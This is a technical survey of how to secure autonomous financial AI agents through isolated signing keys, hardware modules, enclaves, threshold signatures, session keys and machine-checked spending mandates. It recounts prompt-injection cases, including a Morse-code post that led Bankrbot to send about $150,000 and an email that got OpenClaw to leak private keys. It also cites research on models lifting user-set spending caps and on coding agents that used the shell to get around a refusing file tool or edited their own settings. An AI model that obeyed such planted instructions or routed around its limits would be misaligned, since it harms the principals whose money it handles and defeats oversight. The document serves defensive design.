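# Isolated signing and kernel-enforced mandates for autonomous financial agents: design options and what they do and do not protect against

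## How a financial agent moves money and where it can be stopped

An autonomous financial agent is a language model with access to software that can spend money. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on such agents, defines them as systems that hold assets or payment credentials over time, plan and carry out transactions without a person approving each one, and deal with outside systems such as payment networks, exchanges and other agents. An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose money it handles. The word "agent" here covers the model, its tools, its memory and the computer it runs on, because a fault in any of them can change which payment goes out.

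An agent can pay the wrong party because something it read misled it or because it made a mistake. One safeguard is to let the agent propose payments but not complete them. A separate component, the signer, holds the secret key that authorises payments. A program called the guard sits between the agent and the signer and checks each proposed transaction against the mandate, a machine-checkable statement of what the agent may do with the principal's money and until when. How much protection this gives depends on when each check happens during a payment.

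### A treasury agent and one invoice

Suppose a company's treasury agent oversees $200,000. Its mandate lets it pay listed suppliers up to $5,000 per invoice and $20,000 a day. It may also convert currency in trades of up to $25,000 each. A loss budget caps the total value these trades may lose at $5,000 per session, regardless of how each trade looks on its own.

Invoice payments and currency conversions need different limits. The full amount of an invoice payment leaves the account, so a cap on the amount limits the outflow. A conversion brings another currency back, so its cost is the difference in value between what the company gave and what it received. A $25,000 trade at a rate 2% worse than the market costs $500. Ten such trades use up the loss budget, even though each is within the limit on trade size. Mao and colleagues use a four-step scale that runs from agents that only advise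 to agents that run a portfolio alone. This agent is "delegated" on that scale because it acts within policy constraints and people review its work periodically.

Suppose a listed supplier emails the company an invoice for $4,200. The company keeps its money in stablecoins, which are tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for dollars. The tokens are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together.

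**Tool call.** The model reads the invoice and produces text, which cannot move money by itself. A program around the model, called the harness, recognises when the text names a tool and its arguments (here "pay", the supplier, $4,200) and runs that tool. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents typically route all tool calls through one shared dispatch point. The paper's system records every call there, later checks the record against rules, such as no payments to merchants outside an approved list or above a per-payment cap, and compensates the user after a violation. A guard at the same point could instead block the payment, provided the agent has no other way to pay.

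Outsiders often supply the details of a payment, such as the amount and the address. Under x402, a payment protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase initiated, the payee's web server answers a request with the code "402 Payment Required" and machine-readable instructions that set both. The agent then pays and repeats the request.

**Transaction.** The payment tool turns the call into a fixed-format message containing the token, the recipient's address, the amount, a fee and a sequence number that prevents anyone from submitting the transaction twice. The message no longer includes the supplier's name, so a guard needs its own list of supplier addresses to check that the payment is going to the right one.

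**Signature.** An ordinary blockchain account has a private key *k*, a very large secret number, and a matching public key *K* that everyone may know. The signer computes a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *m*) over the message *m*, and any computer on the network can check it by running Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*). Without *k*, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes, and changing one digit of the amount makes the old signature fail. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with access to the key signed exactly this message, but it is no evidence that the principal wanted the payment. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes the key as a bearer asset because, like cash, it gives control to whoever has it, whereas the credentials of an ordinary web service are usually limited in scope.

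Some signed messages let someone else take tokens later instead of moving them immediately. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) holds that protecting the owner requires asking what a signed object lets others do. It proves, within its model, that an object compatible with a mandate must constrain the recipient, the total amount and the execution time. An on-screen summary reading "$4,200 to supplier" does not impose those constraints.

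**Execution and settlement.** After the signed transaction goes out to the network, it waits to be included in a block. It is usually public while it waits, so other traders can profit by placing their own transactions just before or after it. This hardly matters for an invoice, but it can worsen the rate on a currency trade. Once the transaction is in a block, the balances change and the supplier has the money.

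A smart-contract wallet adds a check at this last stage. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain and run by the network's computers. When such a program holds the funds, it can require more than a valid signature. For example, it might accept a temporary "session key" that can pay only listed addresses, at most $5,000 at a time, until Friday. ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard, supports accounts of this kind. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that a plain private key suits agents badly because whoever holds it can move the funds alone, and recommends placing hard constraints such as caps, time windows and approved counterparties as close to the wallet as possible. It also argues that judgements about whether an allowed counterparty is appropriate will often stay off the blockchain. The wallet's conditions hold even if an attacker takes over the agent's computer, as long as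 the contract has no exploitable flaw and the attacker cannot change its settings.

### Why the check has to come early

If the company had paid by card, it could dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card. The bank can then take the money back from the merchant through the card network, which is called a chargeback. The merchant may contest the chargeback and sometimes wins, but somebody has the authority to reverse the payment.

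On a public blockchain, usually nobody can reverse a payment. The network moves tokens only when the account that holds them authorises it, so a refund needs the recipient's cooperation. However, the issuers of some stablecoins can freeze tokens at a given address, which helps if someone notices the problem before the recipient has moved them.

Disputes are not a complete safeguard either when agents pay by conventional means. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Without a record of the mandate, the bank cannot easily tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions or the customer changed their mind.

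### An attack and an error

Prompt injection is the planting of text in something the agent reads so that the agent follows a stranger's instructions. It works because the model receives the principal's request, emails and web pages all as text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and material to read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but the article holds that language models are inherently confusable, so the risk remains.

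In May 2026 an attacker used this weakness against Bankrbot, a bot that makes crypto transfers on written request. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker posted a payment instruction in Morse code on the social network X. The chatbot Grok decoded it in a public reply that addressed Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and sent 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok's account. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the loss at roughly $150,000, while OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. About 80% was later recovered through contact with the recipient. Nobody had stolen a private key. Bankrbot's developer said that an earlier version had a fixed block on replies from Grok, but a rewrite of the software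 had left it out.

The trading agent Lobstar Wilde lost more without any such trick. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given it a crypto wallet and a public account on X, and it had begun sending small gifts to people who asked. In February 2026 a stranger asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, worth about $300 to $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent its entire holding of a token named after it, worth about $441,000 at the market price. According to Pash's explanation in SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, a crash had wiped the agent's working memory, including its record of the roughly 52 million tokens it already owned. After the restart, he said, it bought a small amount for the gift, mistook its whole balance for that purchase and sent it all.

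OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, attributes the transfer to a misread request. According to Pash, the agent read the request correctly but was wrong about its own wallet, which calls for a different remedy. The stranger may well have invented the story, but they did not ask for the whole balance. The size of the loss is also less certain than the headline figure suggests, since the recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000.

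Better resistance to injection could have prevented the Bankrbot transfer but not the Lobstar Wilde loss. Moving the key out of the agent's reach would not have been enough in either case, because a signer without limits would have signed both requests. A $5,000 cap per payment, like the treasury agent's, would have reduced both losses. An allowlist, which limits the agent to approved payees, would have stopped the transfer to the Bankrbot attacker's address, but an agent that regularly gives money to strangers cannot work with one.

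### The reference monitor

The cheapest limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions: never pay more than $5,000. Computer security has had a test for such controls since 1972, when Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the idea of a reference monitor for the US Air Force. The worry then was a malicious user with legitimate access to a shared computer, which is close to the position of an agent that has fallen for an injection. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

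- It must always be invoked. If some program can skip the check, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson judged that GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, failed the size requirement for the mechanism because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The concept also assumes that the hardware works and that users are reliably identified. Both belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly and stay uncompromised for a guarantee to hold.

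For payments, the first requirement means that every transaction must pass the guard before it is signed. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) adapts this idea. Its monitor decides whether a single proposed action may receive a temporary authorisation under the current mandate, and binds the authorisation to that exact action.

An instruction in the prompt meets none of the three requirements, for reasons given in *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The model may not follow the instruction, so the check is not always invoked. The instruction shares the model's input with the text it is meant to govern, so injected text can override it. Its effect also depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can verify in advance.

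Models have become much harder to fool, but attacks still sometimes succeed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic later described its Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of such attacks. These gains make other safeguards easier to maintain. But if each persistent attacker has an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is about 64%, and $200,000 can attract fifty attackers. Spending limits are also unreliable when they depend on the model to follow them. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers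 at Cornell Tech and Yale got nine of ten frontier models to bypass user-set policies and lift spending caps.

Moving the check outside the model is necessary, but Li and colleagues show why it is not sufficient. They tested three coding agents in sealed containers. One of them, Gemini CLI, has a file tool that refuses to write outside its assigned folder. In all five runs, the model used the command shell to write a file outside that folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused. An agent could bypass a $5,000 limit inside its "pay" tool in the same way if it can run another program that reaches the signer. With their permission checks switched off, all three agents could also edit their own settings files, so an agent may be able to raise a limit kept in such a file.

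### Where each design acts

The $4,200 payment offers several places to intervene, and a check at one of them can miss what only becomes visible at another.

| Point on the path | What can stop a bad payment there |
|---|---|
| Before any payment | A mandate with narrow scope and a loss budget; protection of the mandate itself against alteration |
| Model output | Training and prompt rules, which make bad proposals rarer without excluding them |
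| Tool call and transaction | A guard that the agent cannot alter or go around, enforced by the operating system's kernel or another small trusted core; a check of the transaction's effect on balances, permissions and ownership |
| Just before signing | A person's approval on a trusted device, one outside the agent's control that shows the transaction |
| Signature | Isolated signing: the agent can request a signature but can neither read the key nor sign by itself |
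| Execution | Conditions in a smart-contract wallet, tested again in case prices or balances have changed since the guard's check |
| After settlement | A dispute, a freeze or a voluntary refund |

With an ordinary blockchain account, the signature is the last point at which the company can refuse a payment on its own. A smart-contract wallet also lets the company refuse at execution. If the payment goes through a bank, the bank can step in too. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that major US banks are detecting and deleting unauthorised third-party agents that act inside customer accounts. This can keep out an agent the bank does not recognise, but the bank cannot catch a treasury agent it has let in paying the wrong supplier unless it also has the company's list of approved suppliers.

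## Keeping the signing key away from the agent

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it the private key. Mao and colleagues cite OpenClaw, an open-source framework whose agents either control private keys directly or have delegated authority to sign. A key the agent holds usually sits in a file, a setting or a program's memory, where any tool the agent runs may be able to read it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) reports that OpenClaw lost private keys in under five minutes to an email containing injected instructions. Across crypto as a whole, the analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that compromised keys accounted for 43.8% of the funds stolen in hacks in 2024 (cited in Trail of Bits, *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk*, 2025).

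Under isolated signing, the agent can send the signer a message and get back a signature or a refusal. It cannot read the key or produce a valid signature any other way. Here the agent includes the computer it runs on, so hiding the key from the language model alone is not enough. Many software vaults do not meet this definition. Sambrook and Sovio point out that a vault typically releases the raw key into the memory of the server that runs the agent's tools, and anyone who can copy that memory has the key.

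### Stealing a key and misusing a signer

A thief who copies the signing key can sign transactions from their own computer, even after the company shuts down the agent. They can also wait until the balance has grown. To protect its money, the company has to move it to a new account before the thief takes it.

An attacker who misuses a signer has to request each signature from it. Their access ends when the company disconnects the agent or revokes its credentials, and the company can then keep using the account. The signer can also log every request somewhere the attacker cannot edit.

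But while an attacker has access, a signer that signs whatever it receives is as dangerous as a key pasted into the prompt. One transaction can move the treasury agent's entire $200,000, so a second of access is enough to steal it all. Isolation then protects only money that arrives later and any other accounts under the same key.

Resolv, which issues a stablecoin called USR, lost about $26.8 million through its signer on 22 March 2026. Customers deposited collateral, and a service outside the blockchain authorised the creation of new USR. According to CertiK's *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis*, the attacker broke into Resolv's cloud infrastructure and accessed its account with Amazon's Key Management Service. The attacker deposited roughly $100,000 to $200,000 and had 80 million USR created in two transactions. Rekt's *Resolv Labs* traces the breach to a contractor's GitHub credential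 that was compromised at another project, and says the blockchain contract did not limit how much USR the key could create.

Key services of this kind sign on request without releasing the key, so an attacker who can use the service does not need to copy the key. A cap in the contract would have limited the loss no matter where Resolv kept the key.

### What isolation guarantees

The argument for isolated signing rests on three premises:

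1. The network moves the account's money only when it receives a valid signature.
2. Only the signer can produce that signature.
3. The agent can neither read the signer's memory nor alter its code.

If all of these premises hold, no money leaves the account without a request to the signer. The signer may still sign a harmful transaction. Ruling that out requires a further premise, that the signer refuses every harmful transaction. Whether it does depends on the guard and the mandate, not on where the key is stored.

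The premises can also fail in ordinary ways. If the company once gave another party permission to withdraw tokens, that party can take them without a new signature. Anyone who has a forgotten backup of the key can also sign. This is one reason Sambrook and Sovio give their strongest guarantee only for keys that the hardware generated. They also warn against using one key for both the agent and a person's command-line tools. An agent that can run those tools could get signatures without passing any of the checks.

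Sambrook and Sovio measured how much protection isolation alone provides. They gave three language models document-signing tasks and planted hostile instructions in the material. They also told the models to follow everything they read, so the measured rates apply to models that are easy to mislead.

- With the key in an ordinary file, the models revealed it in 8 of 36 attempts. After the researchers moved it into a keystore, there was no file left to reveal.
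- With the keystore as the only protection, the attacker still got a signature on the wrong document in 18 of 108 attempts.
- The researchers then added a program outside the model that compared each document with a fingerprint the operator had registered beforehand. It stopped all 108.

Most of these tests used a software emulator of a hardware keystore, but this does not affect the result on misuse. The fingerprint check would suit an invoice that the company has already approved, but not a currency trade, because nobody can register the exact transaction before the price is known.

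### Where to put the signer

*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, requires that the assets stay safe even if an attacker takes over the server that runs the agent. The common designs meet this requirement to different degrees.

| Design | Where the key is | What an attacker must compromise to get it | Delay and effort per payment | After a full takeover of the agent's host |
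|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Another program's memory on the same machine | The operating system | Almost none | The attacker can take the key |
| Separate machine | That machine's memory or disk | That machine | A network call | The key survives; the attacker can send requests |
| Cloud key service or hardware module | Protected hardware | The hardware, though stolen credentials are enough to use the key | A network or device call | The key survives; the attacker can send requests |
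| Enclave | Readable only inside the enclave | The enclave's code, its hardware or the people who provision it | A network call and a policy check | The key and the checks inside the enclave survive |
| Threshold signing | Split into shares that nobody combines | Enough parties to reach the threshold | Several messages between the parties | The other shares survive, and their holders can refuse |
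| Hardware wallet | A chip in the owner's device | The device | A person's confirmation | The key survives; signing still needs the person |
| Smart-contract account | Owner's key elsewhere; session key with the agent | The owner's device for full control; the host for the session key | Blockchain fees | The attacker gets the session key; the contract's limits survive |

### A separate process or machine

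*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, separates the agent from the signing code inside a web browser. It loads the signing code, the spending rules and the running budget into a background worker with its own memory. The agent runs on the main thread and can reach the signing functions only through an interface that applies the rules. The protocol's guarantee explicitly depends on the agent being unable to call the signing functions directly.

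On a single machine, an attacker with administrator rights can usually read the memory of every process, including the signer's. Running the signer on a separate machine prevents this, but the signer then needs a way to recognise the agent. MetaMask, a crypto wallet maker, recommends a server design in which the agent holds a key that proves its identity and the server protects a separate key that controls the funds.

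An attacker who steals the agent's authentication key can send requests from their own computer. This is less serious than stealing the account's key, because the signer's limits still apply and the owner can revoke the agent's credential without moving any money, but the credential still needs protection. The sample code in Turnkey's *End-User Delegated Agent Signing*, a guide from a signing-infrastructure vendor, reads the credential from an environment variable, one of the places from which ordinary wallet keys leak. The guide advises developers to use short-lived credentials where they can and to store them in a secret manager or hardware module.

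### Key services and hardware modules

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that generates keys and signs with them internally. Cloud key services offer similar protection, and many computers contain a TPM, a small chip with a similar function. The calling program receives only a handle, a number that refers to the key and works only within one session. Copying the computer's memory therefore does not reveal the key.

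The hardware cannot check the reason for a request. A general-purpose module often receives only a hash of the transaction, a fixed-length fingerprint that does not reveal the amount or the payee. In that case, the guard has to read the full transaction before the module signs, and anyone who can bypass the guard and reach the module can get any transaction signed.

Some hardware security modules (HSMs) check a policy before signing. Ledger's *Don’t Give the Agent the Keys* (2026) describes a product for institutions in which a person uses a secure device to set a policy inside an HSM. The HSM signs when the policy's conditions are met, such as two approvals out of three or an amount within a limit. Otherwise, a person has to approve the action on a hardware device.

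An HSM holds the whole key even if it normally waits for several approvals before signing, so an attacker who compromises the module needs none of them. It therefore does not meet the standard in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (Porechna, 2026), which calls a design resistant to unilateral signing only if no participant or component ever has enough material to authorise alone.

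### Enclaves

An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. Unlike a plain key service, it can run the owner's checks beside the key. It can also produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which code is running. The owner can use this to confirm that the expected program is running, but that program may still have a bug.

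In a post co-written by Turnkey's chief technology officer, AWS describes how Turnkey uses several enclaves to produce one signature. A parser extracts the details of the unsigned transaction, and a policy engine compares them with the owner's rules. The signer accepts the policy engine's decision only if it carries the right cryptographic signature. The signer then decrypts the wallet's secret, derives the account's key, signs, and discards the key. The enclaves start only after several Turnkey operators have each built the software themselves, matched it against the attestation, and contributed a share of a master secret.

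According to the post, even a fully compromised agent runtime cannot move funds "outside the policy envelope". This is plausible if the parser, the policy engine and the hardware all work correctly. But an attacker can still spend within the policy. For example, if the policy were the treasury agent's mandate, someone who controlled its host could pay listed suppliers up to $20,000 a day and make bad trades until the loss budget ran out. By Turnkey's own figures, signing takes less than 100 milliseconds and is 100 times faster than alternatives that split the key.

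Catena, which provides financial accounts for agents, adopted Turnkey's enclaves to enforce its customers' rules. Catena's *Binding Policy to Money* explains that the company previously checked an agent's permissions only at the agent and application levels. Catena now also checks them at signing, and claims that neither the agent nor Catena can move funds alone. The added check improves security because someone who takes over the application still has to pass it. Catena's claim that breaking a rule is impossible is too strong, because enforcement depends on Turnkey's code and operators and on Amazon's hardware.

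Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack on enclave hardware in which the attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and also compromises the operating system's kernel. SecurityWeek reports that the attack works against recent Intel and AMD enclaves and also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors. Intel maintains in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its product does not promise to resist physical attacks of this type. None of these reports names Amazon's Nitro system, which Turnkey uses. An attacker who can only send the agent an email cannot carry out TEE.fail, but someone with access to the machine room might. A company that hosts its own enclave therefore has to consider the risk from its own staff, while a cloud customer has to trust the provider's staff.

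PRECOP, an experimental Bitcoin signer, also uses a Nitro enclave. *TEE-Hardened Autonomous Agent Wallet with Simplicity Pre-Execution* describes how the agent drafts a transaction and submits it to the enclave. The enclave replaces the agent's version of the address with its own record, so the agent cannot misdescribe the coins it wants to spend. It then runs the spending rules, written in the contract language Simplicity, and signs only if they return true.

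The developers acknowledge that Bitcoin's network does not run these rules, so it would accept any valid signature made with a stolen key. Their fallback hands control to a group of human administrators after 144 blocks, about a day. This helps if the enclave stops working, but a thief who had extracted the key could use it without waiting.

A companion post, *Letting Untrusted LLMs Sign Bitcoin Batches*, also shows why isolating the key is not enough. Its table of requests includes a "legacy sweep" that takes a transaction and requires no authorisation, although the post says every tool that signs or broadcasts needs a person's authorisation through a separate channel. As documented, anyone able to reach the enclave could use this request to sign for coins at the corresponding older address without seeing the key. This version also checks its limits in ordinary program code instead of Simplicity,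 and the spending limit committed to the blockchain is still a placeholder.

### Threshold signing

Threshold signing divides the power to sign among several parties, a fixed number of whom must cooperate. They produce one ordinary signature, so the method works even for accounts that cannot run a smart contract. The idea is clearest in Schnorr signatures, which Bitcoin supports, because they are built from sums.

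Suppose the agent's host and a co-signer elsewhere share an account. Let *G* be a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying *G* by a secret number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. Sums of secret numbers wrap around at a very large prime.

1. **Keys.** The host picks a random secret *x*₁ and the co-signer picks *x*₂. They exchange *X*₁ = *x*₁*G* and *X*₂ = *x*₂*G*. The account's public key is *X* = *X*₁ + *X*₂, and its private key is *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, a sum that neither party computes.
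2. **Nonces.** For each message *m*, the parties pick fresh random numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂. They exchange *R*₁ = *r*₁*G* and *R*₂ = *r*₂*G*, and add them to get *R*.
3. **Challenge.** Both compute *c* = H(*R*, *X*, *m*), where H is a public hash function. This ties the signature to the message.
4. **Partial signatures.** The host computes *s*₁ = *r*₁ + *c x*₁, and the co-signer computes *s*₂ = *r*₂ + *c x*₂.
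5. **Combination.** The sum is *s* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ = (*r*₁ + *r*₂) + *c*(*x*₁ + *x*₂). The pair (*R*, *s*) is the signature, and the network accepts it if *sG* = *R* + *cX*.

For example, let sums wrap around at 101, with *x*₁ = 30, *x*₂ = 45, *r*₁ = 12, *r*₂ = 20 and *c* = 7. Then *s*₁ = 12 + 7 × 30 = 222, which wraps to 20, and *s*₂ = 20 + 7 × 45 = 335, which wraps to 32. Their sum is 52. Neither party holds the whole key, 75, but someone who did would produce the same signature, because 12 + 20 + 7 × 75 = 557, which also wraps to 52.

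The partial signature *s*₁ does not reveal *x*₁, because the unknown *r*₁ masks it. If *r*₁ is used twice with different challenges, the two partial signatures give two equations, and anyone who has both can solve for *x*₁. Real protocols need further protection because, in the simple version above, the co-signer could wait for *X*₁ and then announce *X*₂ = *yG* − *X*₁ for some *y* it knows. The joint key would then be *yG*, and the co-signer could sign alone. MuSig2, a standard Schnorr protocol for joint signatures, prevents this by weighting each party's key with a factor that depends on all the keys.

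If a vendor creates the whole key and then splits it, the design fails Porechna's test because the vendor once had the power to sign alone. The parties must also exchange messages for each signature. If both shares are necessary, losing one makes the money inaccessible, but a scheme that needs any two of three shares avoids that problem. Porechna adds that the shares and the protocol are tied to one signature algorithm, so moving to algorithms that resist quantum computers would mean replacing them.

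For a financial agent, the most important design choice is which requests the co-signer will sign. An attacker who takes over the host gets *x*₁, which is useless alone. But if the co-signer returns *s*₂ for every message it receives, the attacker can request it and empty the account as quickly as before, even though the whole key is now harder to steal.

The second share adds protection against misuse only if its holder decides separately whether to sign. The co-signer needs its own copy of the mandate, and it must read the transaction and compute *c* itself. If it accepts *c* from the host, it may sign a transaction it has not checked. Running different software also helps, because the same bug is then less likely to affect both parties.

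### Hardware wallets

A hardware wallet keeps the key in a small device with its own screen and signs after its owner presses a button. Ledger (2026), which makes such devices, released a preview of Ledger Agent Stack in June, a toolkit that lets an agent read balances and prepare transfers or swaps while the key stays on the device. Ledger claims that a compromised agent can ask for a signature but cannot obtain one without the owner. If the device is sound, an attacker who takes over the host cannot move money alone, but can still send a harmful transaction to the owner for approval, and the owner has to recognise it on a small screen.

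SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026) reports that Ledger's new device apps can also control access to services such as GitHub. That matters because an attacker may reach a signer through someone's login, as happened at Resolv.

This approach takes a person's time at every signature. Ledger has since described an approval queue called Agent Intent for agents that run remotely. In one of Ledger's examples, the agent drafts a purchase if the price of ether falls 10% within a day. If that happens at night, the draft waits until the owner wakes up, and the price may have moved again by then. In the same documentation, Ledger describes the tools as early-stage and offers them without warranty.

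To reduce the delay, Ledger proposes letting hardware sign automatically within a policy and asking a person to approve everything else. But a compromised agent could then obtain signatures for anything the policy allows without the owner's approval, so the policy would need to be as strict as an enclave's.

### Session keys

With a smart-contract account, the agent usually holds the session key and can sign with it alone, so the design isolates only the owner's key. An attacker who takes over the host can copy the session key and use it from anywhere, within its limits, until the owner revokes it, which the owner can do without abandoning the account. The agent can make routine payments without a person or a separate signing service, but the owner pays blockchain fees for the contract's checks.

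Those checks can be faulty. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an audit by the security firm Quantstamp that found two serious flaws in one such account. One let a session key with a spending limit drain the account because the check did not allow for changes across several calls. With an error of that kind, ten payments in one batch might each be checked against the same unspent allowance and pass. The other flaw gave all session keys the same permissions, so a key meant for small payments could have had the powers of a much broader one.

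*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines an Ethereum standard for agent wallets that execute a transaction only with cryptographic proof that the action complies with the owner's policy, so a signature from the agent's key is no longer enough.

The treasury company could also combine these forms of custody, so that one limits the damage if another fails. It could keep its owner's key on a hardware wallet, needed only to change limits or revoke access, and put the agent's session key in an enclave. Someone who took over the agent's host would find neither key there. If a flaw in the enclave leaked the session key, the contract would still cap supplier payments at $20,000 a day until the owner revoked the key.

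## What a mandate has to say

A signer that refuses harmful requests needs a way to recognise them. The mandate provides one, as a function *M*(*t*, *h*) that returns yes or no. Its inputs are the proposed transaction *t*, including the time of the request, and the history *h* of transactions the agent has executed. The guard passes a transaction to the signer only if *M* returns yes.

A mandate cannot set a daily limit without using the transaction history. Suppose the company tried to limit supplier payments to $20,000 a day with a rule *f*(*t*) that depends only on the current transaction *t*. Five invoices of $4,200 arrive on the same day. The agent should be able to pay any one of them if it has paid nothing else, so *f* has to accept each. But the result of *f* doesn't depend on whether the other four were paid, so it accepts all five, for a total of $21,000. A lower cap per payment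 does not help, because the agent can make more payments.

The history also has to include payments that the guard has approved but the network has not yet executed, or five invoices submitted within a second could all pass. In the experimental internet draft *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) points out that a signed token alone cannot enforce a budget that several copies of a system share. The draft proposes reserving part of the budget before each action and reconciling the record afterwards.

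### The treasury agent's mandate

With the missing details filled in, the treasury agent's mandate could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Principal | The company, identified by its owner key |
| Agent key | The public half of the agent's session key |
| Assets | Dollar and euro stablecoins in the operating account |
| Permitted actions | Pay an invoice; convert between the two currencies on one named exchange |
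| Payees | The addresses on the company's signed supplier list |
| Amount per transaction | $5,000 per invoice; $25,000 per conversion |
| Cumulative amount | $20,000 in invoices in any 24 hours; $5,000 in conversion losses per session |
| Start and expiry | 1 to 31 December 2026 |
| Revocation | By the owner key, at any time |
| Right to delegate further | None |

The guard first confirms that the agent's key signed the request, that the mandate is in force and that the company has not revoked it. It then applies one of two tests to the amount *a*:

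- An invoice payment passes if the recipient is on the supplier list, *a* ≤ $5,000 and *P* + *a* ≤ $20,000, where *P* is the total of invoice payments in the past 24 hours.
- A conversion passes if it uses the named exchange, the proceeds return to the company's account, *a* ≤ $25,000 and *C* + *c* ≤ $5,000. Here *c* is the value given up minus the value received, at a reference price, or zero if the company gains. *C* is the total of such losses so far in the session.

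Any other transaction fails. If the agent has paid $16,800 in the past 24 hours, the largest invoice it can still pay is $3,200.

Small changes in wording would alter what this mandate permits. A limit per calendar day would let the agent pay $20,000 just before midnight and another $20,000 just after. If the proceeds of a conversion could go to any address, the agent could use a $25,000 trade to pay that amount to anyone. An employee has to open each new session, because otherwise the agent could reset its own loss budget by opening one.

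A cumulative limit also has to cover all payees together. Without an overall ceiling, each payee in a mandate from Dakota, a payments company, has a separate budget, so adding a payee raises the total the agent can spend even though nobody has changed an amount. Dakota therefore accepts a new payee only if the rule has an overall ceiling.

### Denylists and capabilities

A mandate can be a denylist, which permits everything it does not name, or a capability, which permits the agent to take only the actions it names, on the things it names. An individual draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the internet standards body, takes the second approach, so an empty scope permits nothing.

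Capabilities are an old solution to the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy usually has ambient authority, meaning that its identity lets it act on anything it can name. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* argues that each permission should instead specify both the action and the resource. Permission to pay twelve specified suppliers is a capability in this sense, whereas a login to the company's bank account gives ambient authority.

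Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tested the difference with a system called CapScope. They define a capability as a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a kind of effect (reading a file, writing a file or running a command) and *φ* is a test of the details, such as whether the file is in a given folder. A tool call goes through only if the agent holds a capability for that kind of effect and the call passes the capability's test. CapScope fixes the task's maximum permissions before any agent reads the project's files, so text planted in those files cannot expand the permissions.

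The experiment used software repair, not payments. Each of five small Python projects had one bug. An orchestrator handed out the work, a runner ran the tests, a patcher edited the code and a verifier ran the tests again. The researchers planted instructions in one of five places, such as the project's README file or the output of its tests. They ran every combination of project and place three times under each of four permission schemes, for a total of 75 runs per scheme.

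| Permission scheme | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Denylist | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One allowlist per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| Capabilities, separate for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The denylist made almost no difference because the planted instructions were to take ordinary actions, such as writing to a project file. A payment denylist has the same weakness, since it can contain the addresses of known thieves but not an address that a thief has just created.

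Switching from a denylist to an allowlist accounts for only part of the improvement. The shared allowlist still let 33 attacks through. Because the repair requires editing code, it gave every agent permission to edit, including the one reading the poisoned test output. CapScope gave that permission only to the patcher. The model could not be relied on to refuse, since it still attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs under CapScope.

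CapScope's runs took more than twice as long on average as those with the denylist, partly because agents kept retrying blocked actions, and five runs reached the 15-minute time limit. In two of the seven failed repairs, the permissions were too narrow for the work. Attacks got past CapScope because permissions were wider than the subtask needed or because planted text influenced how the orchestrator handed them out. Bouras and colleagues tested only one model on small tasks, so the exact rates may not carry over to finance. Still, a treasury could divide work in the same way, with one agent reading supplier emails without any power to pay and another making payments without reading emails, though the second would still depend on what the first told it.

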